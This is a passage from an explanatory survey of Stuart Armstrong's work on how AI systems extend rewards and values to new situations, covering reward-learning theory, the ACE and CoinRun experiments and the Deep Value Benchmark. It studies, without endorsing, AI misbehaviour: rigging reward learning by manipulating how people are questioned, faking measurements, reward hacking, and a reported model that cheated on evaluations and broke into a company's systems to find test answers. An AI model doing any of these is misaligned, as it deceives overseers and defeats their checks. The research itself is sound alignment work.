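An AI can also be cautious about features that its reward leaves out. Armstrong imagines an AI that learns to tell happy humans from sad ones and then replaces all humans with humanoid robots. Both groups in the training data were equally human, so the reward didn't depend on being human. He proposes penalizing unusual environments by $\log Q(e)$, where $Q(e)$ is the probability of environment $e$ in the training model. An environment with a one in ten probability gets −2.3, and one with a one in a million probability gets −13.8.

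He combines this with the training reward $R$ as $(\max R - R)\cdot\log Q(e)$. The penalty disappears when $R$ reaches its maximum, so a world of perfectly "happy" robots would go unpenalized. Adding a multiple of $\log Q(e)$ to the reward would avoid that problem.

Either way, the penalty is too strict. If the model includes the date, everything after training is unfamiliar. In *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, Armstrong recalls his example of a super-surgeon AI that might hurt its patients to keep their pain after surgery at the usual level. Designers can add training examples that include robots, or allow some features to change, such as the date or the amount of pain. But each feature they allow to change creates another way for the AI to go wrong.

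The same post proposes that AIs learn which changes matter by watching simulated worlds where life is going acceptably. People usually eat the sushi they order and rarely leave a precious vase on a conveyor belt where it will smash. An AI could learn from this to leave the sushi alone and rescue the vase, whereas a formula that only limits change would treat the two alike. Armstrong expects the first such AIs to be far too conservative, and would then try to make them less cautious without losing the good behaviour.

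### Asking people

The AI can also ask for more labelled examples. The survey AI should ask about someone who smiles and leaves without filling in the survey, because its two candidate rewards differ on that case. Asking about someone who smiles and clicks "happy" would be useless, since both candidates treat that case the same way. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) selects the questions that should reveal the most about the true reward. Armstrong's slightly different criterion is that the best question separates candidates that have high weights and are hard to maximise together. If two rewards differ in meaning but call for the same policy, an answer that separates them is informative but doesn't change what the AI does.

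This works only if people can answer. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies agents that learn a proxy goal because it matches the true goal in most training situations. Its method needs a reliable reward signal in the rare situations where the two goals differ. The case that matters most for splintering is when the true goal is itself unclear in those situations, and the paper leaves that to future work.

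A further problem arises when the AI can predict people's answers. If one wording of a question would lead them to endorse one reward and another wording would lead them to endorse a different one, the AI can choose its own reward, with their approval, by choosing the wording.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child is choosing a career by choosing whom to ask. The paper calls such a process *riggable*. In an *unriggable* process, the AI's actions don't change the reward function it can expect to learn, averaged over the possible outcomes.

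That condition is too weak. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI scores a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to score a point if its opponent wins instead. The chance of ending up with the goal "white wins" is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the AI will make the switch. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition, *uninfluenceable*, in which the reward depends only on facts about the environment that the AI can discover but not change. The child's process meets this condition if the parents are certain to agree.

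Armstrong suggests giving an AI that asks about its reward a collection of sample questions and answers that people have labelled as manipulative or not. The AI would choose questions that resemble the honest ones and sometimes propose new examples for people to label. This delays the problem, but a powerful enough AI could eventually find an apparently honest question that leads to any answer it likes, and could also influence how people label the examples.

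At that point, Armstrong writes, people can't teach the AI anything more, because it already knows each lesson and how it could have obtained the opposite lesson. It would have to use its own judgement to extend the reward, the training data and the idea of manipulation together. He would add a final layer of caution, and he suspects that an AI that copies human caution won't be cautious enough.

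Manipulation is a hard concept to hand over in this way. In 2026, Armstrong gave the example of an AI that says "Do this or your child dies; no time to explain". People would want to hear that if it were true, but they would not want the AI to have created the danger or let it develop. Whether the message is manipulative depends on much more than its wording. He had already told AXRP that asking people is a stopgap for current systems and will not ultimately work.

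### When several extensions remain

Armstrong hopes AIs can learn to extend values by the methods people use. One method is to ask why a value matters. People care about happiness mainly as an inner state, so if smiles and inner happiness stop going together, an AI should go by the inner state. Another is to use *meta-preferences*, preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting them to be consistent or simple. If these still allow several answers, the AI should accept that there is nothing more to learn and pursue a cautious mixture of them.

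He responded the same way when Daniel Filan suggested on AXRP that someone must just pick one extension. Armstrong's example was legal equality, which grew out of many conflicting instincts about fairness. If people started again from those instincts, they might reach a different principle. But he thinks people can often combine such alternatives because most values have diminishing returns. Few people could say how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, yet most plausible answers lead to a world that contains both art and living people.

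A mixture fails when the candidates are direct opposites. An AI can easily combine a goal of making paperclips with a goal of human flourishing, but there is no good compromise between reducing suffering and increasing it. Filan asked why a value and its reversal wouldn't average out to nothing. Armstrong answered that a sudden reversal is no more plausible than a sudden doubling, so strange extensions tend to cancel. If an AI gives equal weight to keeping a value, reversing it and doubling it, the average is $(1 - 1 + 2)/3$, which keeps the value's direction at two thirds of its original strength.

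That result depends on the weights, and Armstrong accepted that choosing them requires some starting assumption, as scientific reasoning does. He would favour extensions that are simple, behave like other human values, and fit people's meta-preferences. He would also exclude wireheading directly if he could, and gave 40% odds that a formula can define wireheading clearly enough to do this. He called the cautious mixture "more a placeholder than a full method".

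### The programme of 2026

Armstrong's sequence *Value Generalisation Program* turns these ideas into a three-stage plan. In the first stage, an AI learns to recognise when a situation is new in a way that bears on its values. Every situation is new in some way, so an AI that stopped for every novelty would be useless. The 2021 measure already makes part of this distinction, because it stays at zero when a new feature changes no plausible reward. Armstrong thinks an AI that could only recognise value-relevant changes and stop would already be worth selling.

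In the second stage, the AI works out which concepts are relevant to the new situation. In an old story, Plato defined a human being as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken in reply. Armstrong points out that someone could describe Diogenes as gripping a small, pale and rather stupid fellow by the neck. A listener would probably conclude that the fellow was human, because the description leaves out the key fact that Diogenes is holding a chicken. An AI that asks for help could mislead people in the same way, even unintentionally, so it must choose the relevant facts before it can ask a good question. The 2021 proposal largely took the relevant features for granted.

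The third stage is to extend the values and reach a decision. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) adds that the AI should then criticise its decision and repeat the process, with outside feedback. It should need people less often as it improves. He has not published an algorithm for the three stages, and when a reader asked for concrete examples, he said he would not share all the details.

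He argues that extending values is harder than extending factual concepts. Scientists refined the concept of heat and discarded vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special life force, because they could test both against observations. An AI can likewise drop "human" from its physics if it predicts better by modelling atoms. But if its goal is to prevent human suffering, it can't drop "suffering" when the concept stops being useful for prediction. It has to find a successor, and even unlimited observation would not settle which one, because the choice is partly moral. Giving up a value, as many people have given up defending family honour by revenge, is also a moral decision.

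The AI must also adopt the extended values as its own goals. Armstrong notes that an AI may know exactly what people would want and still pursue something else, so he doubts that greater capability alone will solve the problem.

Conversely, Armstrong does expect research on extending values to make AIs more capable. To extend "smiling" towards "true happiness", an AI must learn how smiles, hormones and reported feelings are related, and how each can change. It must also learn how to maximise each candidate reward, since a reward that suddenly becomes very easy to maximise is probably a bad proxy. An AI could apply the same skills to any other goal. Armstrong says he will look for methods without this side effect but is not optimistic. One reader doubted that the research would improve capabilities much.

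Armstrong concludes that researchers should start early, while AIs are weaker and easier to control, instead of trying to add the ability to a highly capable system later. He argues that if AIs learn to generalise well about facts without this research, the research adds less danger but becomes more urgent.

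## Tests on images, games and language models

Most of the experiments come from Aligned AI, the Oxford company that Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong founded. It was still active in November 2025, when it announced a podcast hosted by Gorman, its chief executive (Aligned AI, 2025).

The experiments concern *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays capable in a new environment but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, write $R$ for the intended reward, $R'$ for another reward and $\pi^R$ for the policy that maximises $R$. An agent with policy $\pi$ misgeneralises if

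$$\pi \approx \pi^{R'} \approx \pi^{R} \ \text{ in training, but } \ \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \not\approx \pi^{R} \ \text{ in the new environment.}$$

This definition assumes that $R$ has a clear meaning in the new environment, but a splintered reward may have several good extensions. The experiments therefore cover the easier case, where the experimenters know the right answer and don't give it to the AI.

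### Faces and words

In 2022, Aligned AI released HappyFaces, a set of face pictures with a word written across each one. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every unsmiling face has "SAD". An ordinary classifier would probably learn to read the word, which is more prominent than the expression. This could be what the developers intended, because the labels would be the same if they wanted a program that extracts text.

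The algorithm also receives unlabelled pictures, some of which show a smiling face with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY". It has to produce one classifier for expressions and another for words, without being told which pictures have a mismatched face and word. The *mix rate* is the share of unlabelled pictures with such a mismatch. A low mix rate makes the task harder but more useful, since an AI should ideally notice an ambiguity after very few odd cases. Aligned AI's eventual aim was a method that needs only one such case.

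The test pictures contain all four combinations of word and expression equally often. Two classifiers that both read the word would get every word and half the expressions right, for an average of 0.75, so only scores above that are informative. Aligned AI reported a best score of 0.925 at a 10% mix rate. Over mix rates from 0 to 30%, the best normalised score was 0.903, where 1 is perfect.

The company compared its method with DivDis, which Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that DivDis trains several classifiers on one shared network and pushes their predictions on the unlabelled data towards statistical independence. If smiles and words are each evenly split, independent classifiers disagree on half the pictures. But at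 a 10% mix rate, the correct pair of classifiers disagrees on only a tenth of them, so DivDis penalises the correct answer. It works best at a mix rate of about 50%.

Once an algorithm has both classifiers, it can ask a person how to label a smiling face marked "SAD". The answer settles both the label of that picture and what the whole task is.

One commenter objected that HappyFaces is really a test of clustering. A program could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups by appearance. Two of the groups, A and B, would match the labelled happy and sad pictures. With the remaining groups, C and D, the program could then form two classifiers, one that counts A and C as happy and B and D as sad, and another that counts A and D as happy and B and C as sad. The commenter didn't expect this simple version to win, because it ignores the labels while sorting, but thought a specialised clustering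 method might do well.

An AI might well use clustering to find the possible meanings of its reward, but HappyFaces makes this easier by fixing the number of features at two, each with two values. In a new environment, nobody can tell the AI how many features coincided in its training data.

### A coin in a new place

The next test used CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a coin. The level ends if the agent touches lava or a monster, or after 1,000 steps. Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" therefore earned identical rewards. They then tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place.

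The standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of these levels, while a program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The standard agent's score is therefore weak evidence that it had even partly learned to look for coins. In one level, it went past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

The researchers then tried ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). Their agent explored 50 of the new levels without any reward and recorded the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. One version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For another version, a person looked at a high-scoring image for each function and chose the one that showed the intended goal, which provided a single bit of information.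 The agent then trained for 100,000 steps in the new levels with the chosen function as its reward.

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin | Gain over always going right |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE, one bit of human feedback | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The phrase "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation" in the paper's full title is too strong. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Some of those failures may be due to poor play, but we can't tell how many because the paper has no comparison with an agent trained to get randomly placed coins. The agent did turn back for the coin in the level where the standard agent got stuck at the wall, which is good evidence that its goal changed. But this was one game with two candidate goals, and ACE was then a proprietary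 algorithm that outsiders couldn't examine. According to the abstract, ACE used no new reward information in the new environment. That is true of the agent that averaged the rewards, but when a person chooses between two rewards, the choice provides one bit of information about the reward.

Feedback was easy to get here because pictures could show both goals. A reader of Armstrong's earlier work doubted that this would carry over to an advanced AI whose abstract concepts splinter, since there may be no picture to show people. The AI could work out how to ask, but it would first have to want to know what people meant, so asking would no longer be a separate safeguard on its motives.

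ACE also needed examples of the new situation. Armstrong told Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* (2023) that he saw good progress with about half of the 50 levels, and that the company wanted ACE to find the right goal the first time it encountered unfamiliar data. This matters for safety because an AI may not be able to train on a dangerous situation beforehand.

### How ACE separates two concepts

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, published a version of the algorithm for classifying images and text. Suppose that a program has to tell waterbirds from land birds, and that in the labelled pictures all the waterbirds are over water and all the land birds are over land. ACE trains two classifiers, called heads, on a shared network. Both heads learn to give the correct labels. On the unlabelled pictures, ACE does the following:

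1. It estimates how likely the heads are to disagree about each picture. If head 1 gives a 0.6 probability of "waterbird" and head 2 gives 0.3, the probability that head 1 says "waterbird" and head 2 says "land bird" is $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. If both heads give 0.9, it is only $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$.
2. It selects the pictures with the highest probability of disagreement in each direction. The user decides how many by setting a lower bound on the mix rate. With 1,000 pictures and a bound of 10%, ACE would select 50 for each direction.
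3. It trains the heads as if they were right to disagree about the selected pictures, and leaves the other pictures alone.
4. It repeats this with each new batch, raising the bound gradually from zero to the chosen level.

Let $S_{01}$ be the pictures selected for head 1 to answer 0 and head 2 to answer 1, and let $S_{10}$ be those selected for the opposite answers. If each set has $k$ pictures, ACE minimises

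$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in S_{01}}\big[\ell(0\mid x,\theta_1)+\ell(1\mid x,\theta_2)\big]+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in S_{10}}\big[\ell(1\mid x,\theta_1)+\ell(0\mid x,\theta_2)\big]$$

alongside the usual loss on the labelled pictures. Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of the heads, and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as a head gives less probability to the answer shown. Small differences between the heads grow until, if all goes well, one head goes by the bird and the other by the background.

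The disagreement is *selective* because the heads can still agree about ordinary cases, such as a waterbird over water. D-BAT, a rival method, pushes its classifiers to disagree about every unlabelled picture, which is right only if the two features always conflict. Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of classifiers achieves the lowest possible loss under ACE if the bound for each direction is no higher than the true rate. ACE therefore doesn't penalise the correct pair, but training may not find it. The correct answer also has the lowest possible loss in ordinary training, which usually fails to find it.

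The researchers tested the methods on six datasets in which two features always coincided in the labelled data, at mix rates from 10% to 100%. With its bound at 10%, ACE did best when the true mix rate was 10%. With its bound at 50%, it did best at mix rates of 50% and above, but poorly below that. DivDis peaked at 50% and D-BAT at 100%. In all these comparisons, they used test labels to decide which head stood for which concept, so the scores measure how well a method produces the right candidates, not whether it can choose between them.

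The original Waterbirds dataset is easier because its labelled pictures include a few birds on the "wrong" background. The table gives each method's accuracy in percent when it had only the bird labels. "Worst group" is the combination of bird and background on which the method recognised the bird least accurately.

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
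| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, bound 10% | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, bound 50% | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

ACE's clearest advantage over DivDis is in learning the background as a separate concept. Its lead in recognising birds is within the variation between runs. The choice of bound mattered more, since lowering it from 50% to 10% reduced the worst-group score by 17 points.

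Another experiment, closer to wireheading, tested ACE on *measurement tampering*, in which an AI fakes the readings that people use to judge its work. The researchers gave ACE labelled cases with reliable readings and unlabelled cases in which about 10% were fake successes. Tampering can make a bad outcome look good but never the reverse, so they had ACE encourage disagreement in only that direction. This also let them tell which head to trust without asking a person. On both datasets, ACE beat DivDis and the simple baselines but trailed the best existing method, which looks for readings that contradict each other. On one dataset, ACE came within a percentage point of that method. But ACE ignored the suspect readings, so it might still help against an AI that makes its fake readings agree with each other.

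Daniels and colleagues describe two main limitations. Users have to choose the bound well. A rise in the loss can show that a bound is too high, but the researchers set their threshold for detecting this partly by looking at the right answers. The heads may also learn to disagree about something irrelevant while still fitting the labelled data.

Benoit and colleagues had found similar weaknesses in DivDis and D-BAT. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the unlabelled data moved away from the mix that suited each method, and by up to 20 points when they used the second-best network design or pretraining instead of the best. They could make one network succeed while another did no better than chance, and then reverse the result, by changing only the unlabelled data. Training more than two classifiers did not meaningfully improve results.

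ACE partly solves the problem with unlabelled data, because it works across a range of mix rates. But its main tests used one large image network and one language network, always with two heads. They don't show how much ACE depends on the network, or how well it would work with a reward that could mean five different things.

### Values and surface preferences

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar design to language models. A model reads about a user who repeatedly chooses between two AI tools. For example, the user might always prefer a tool that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The model then has to predict whether the user would choose an informal tool that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. Its prediction shows whether it has extended the user's value (avoiding harm)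 or the surface preference (formal language) to the new choice.

The benchmark combines eleven values, such as fidelity, tradition and benevolence, with twenty pairs of preferences that people had judged to be shallow. The settings include healthcare, finance and law. Each model answered 12,000 questions, after seeing 5, 20 or 40 of the user's earlier choices.

On average, the nine models followed the value in 30% of cases, and every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 40%, and GPT-4.1 scored 24%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and seeing more examples made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often focused on the surface features. When told to follow the deeper value, the models still averaged only 33%.

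The earlier choices fit both explanations equally well, so not every prediction that lowers the score is necessarily an error. Someone who always chooses the formal tool may just like formal language, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-based choice isn't always reasonable. But this ambiguity doesn't explain why scores remained low when the models were instructed to follow the deeper value. The models did well when told which value each option expressed, so their main difficulty was probably inferring the value from examples. In a related experiment, people predicted the user's choice correctly 91% of the time, but they had been told which value the user preferred, so they weren't doing the same task.

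The models could answer only "Option A" or "Option B", so the benchmark shows which extension a model favours, but not whether it noticed that there were two. An AI needs to notice this when its reward splinters. The newest models tested date from April 2025, so we can't infer from the scores how the models of late 2026 would do.

### Do language models generalise?

In 2026, Armstrong argued that language models lack what he calls strong generalisation, the mix of abilities that lets people work and plan in new situations without losing track of what is going on. He said they recombine a vast amount of training data and master benchmarks, but cannot carry that performance over to the real world.

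He tried his disguised description of Diogenes and the plucked chicken on Claude 5 Fable, a model made by Anthropic. Claude answered that the "fellow" was human. It recognised the resemblance to the old story and suggested using a plucked bird to attack the definition, but it didn't consider that the fellow might be a plucked bird.

The mistake is striking, but it is weak evidence of a gap between models and people, since Armstrong expects people to make it too. A commenter added that Diogenes's audience could see the chicken, while a language model gets only a few words. Armstrong replied that better scene descriptions would solve this case but fail in others, and that AIs will have to deal with misleading descriptions. He pointed to self-driving cars, which he said still need human oversight because they can't generalise reliably.

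Other commenters thought he underrated the models. One accepted that they generalise worse than people but thought people exaggerate the difference, and suggested household robotics as a better test than most benchmarks. Another argued that language models learn human values from human writing, so their values should extend to about as wide a range of situations as people's do, unless later training spoils this. *alignment is proven tractable* (2026) goes further, claiming that people can now convey to a computer both what they mean and what they actually prefer. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was more cautious. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

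One commenter pointed out, and Armstrong agreed, that even if models become good at unfamiliar tasks, that won't settle how they extend values to new situations. A client who orders software usually knows roughly what it should do and can test it, but when a reward splinters, people may not yet have decided what they want. In Armstrong's example, an AI in a boat race discovers that it can score the most points by going in circles forever. The AI needs skill to find this trick, but it won't learn from getting better at the game whether the points still represent what the designers wanted.

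A reader of the CoinRun results argued that the problem should fade as AIs improve, because an AI able to do science would treat "get the coin" and "go right" as rival hypotheses. It could then test them by trying each goal or asking a person. But trying each goal in the new levels would teach the AI nothing, because it gets no reward there. Asking would work if the AI cares about the answer and people have an answer to give.

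Capable AIs don't always do a task as intended. One of Armstrong's commenters wrote that the evaluation group METR had been unable to assess OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because it cheated so much, and that a more capable model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. "Do the task" and "get a passing result" may be almost indistinguishable in training, and a more skilled AI finds more ways to get a passing result without doing the task.

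Armstrong plans to set benchmarks for each stage of his new programme, but warns that a model can pass such tests without having the ability they are meant to measure. ACE learned to separate tanks from the dark skies that appeared with them in its training pictures. He says a large image model could probably now do the same just by having seen enough tanks and forests. The pictures would no longer be out-of-distribution for that model, so its success wouldn't show what it would do with something new.
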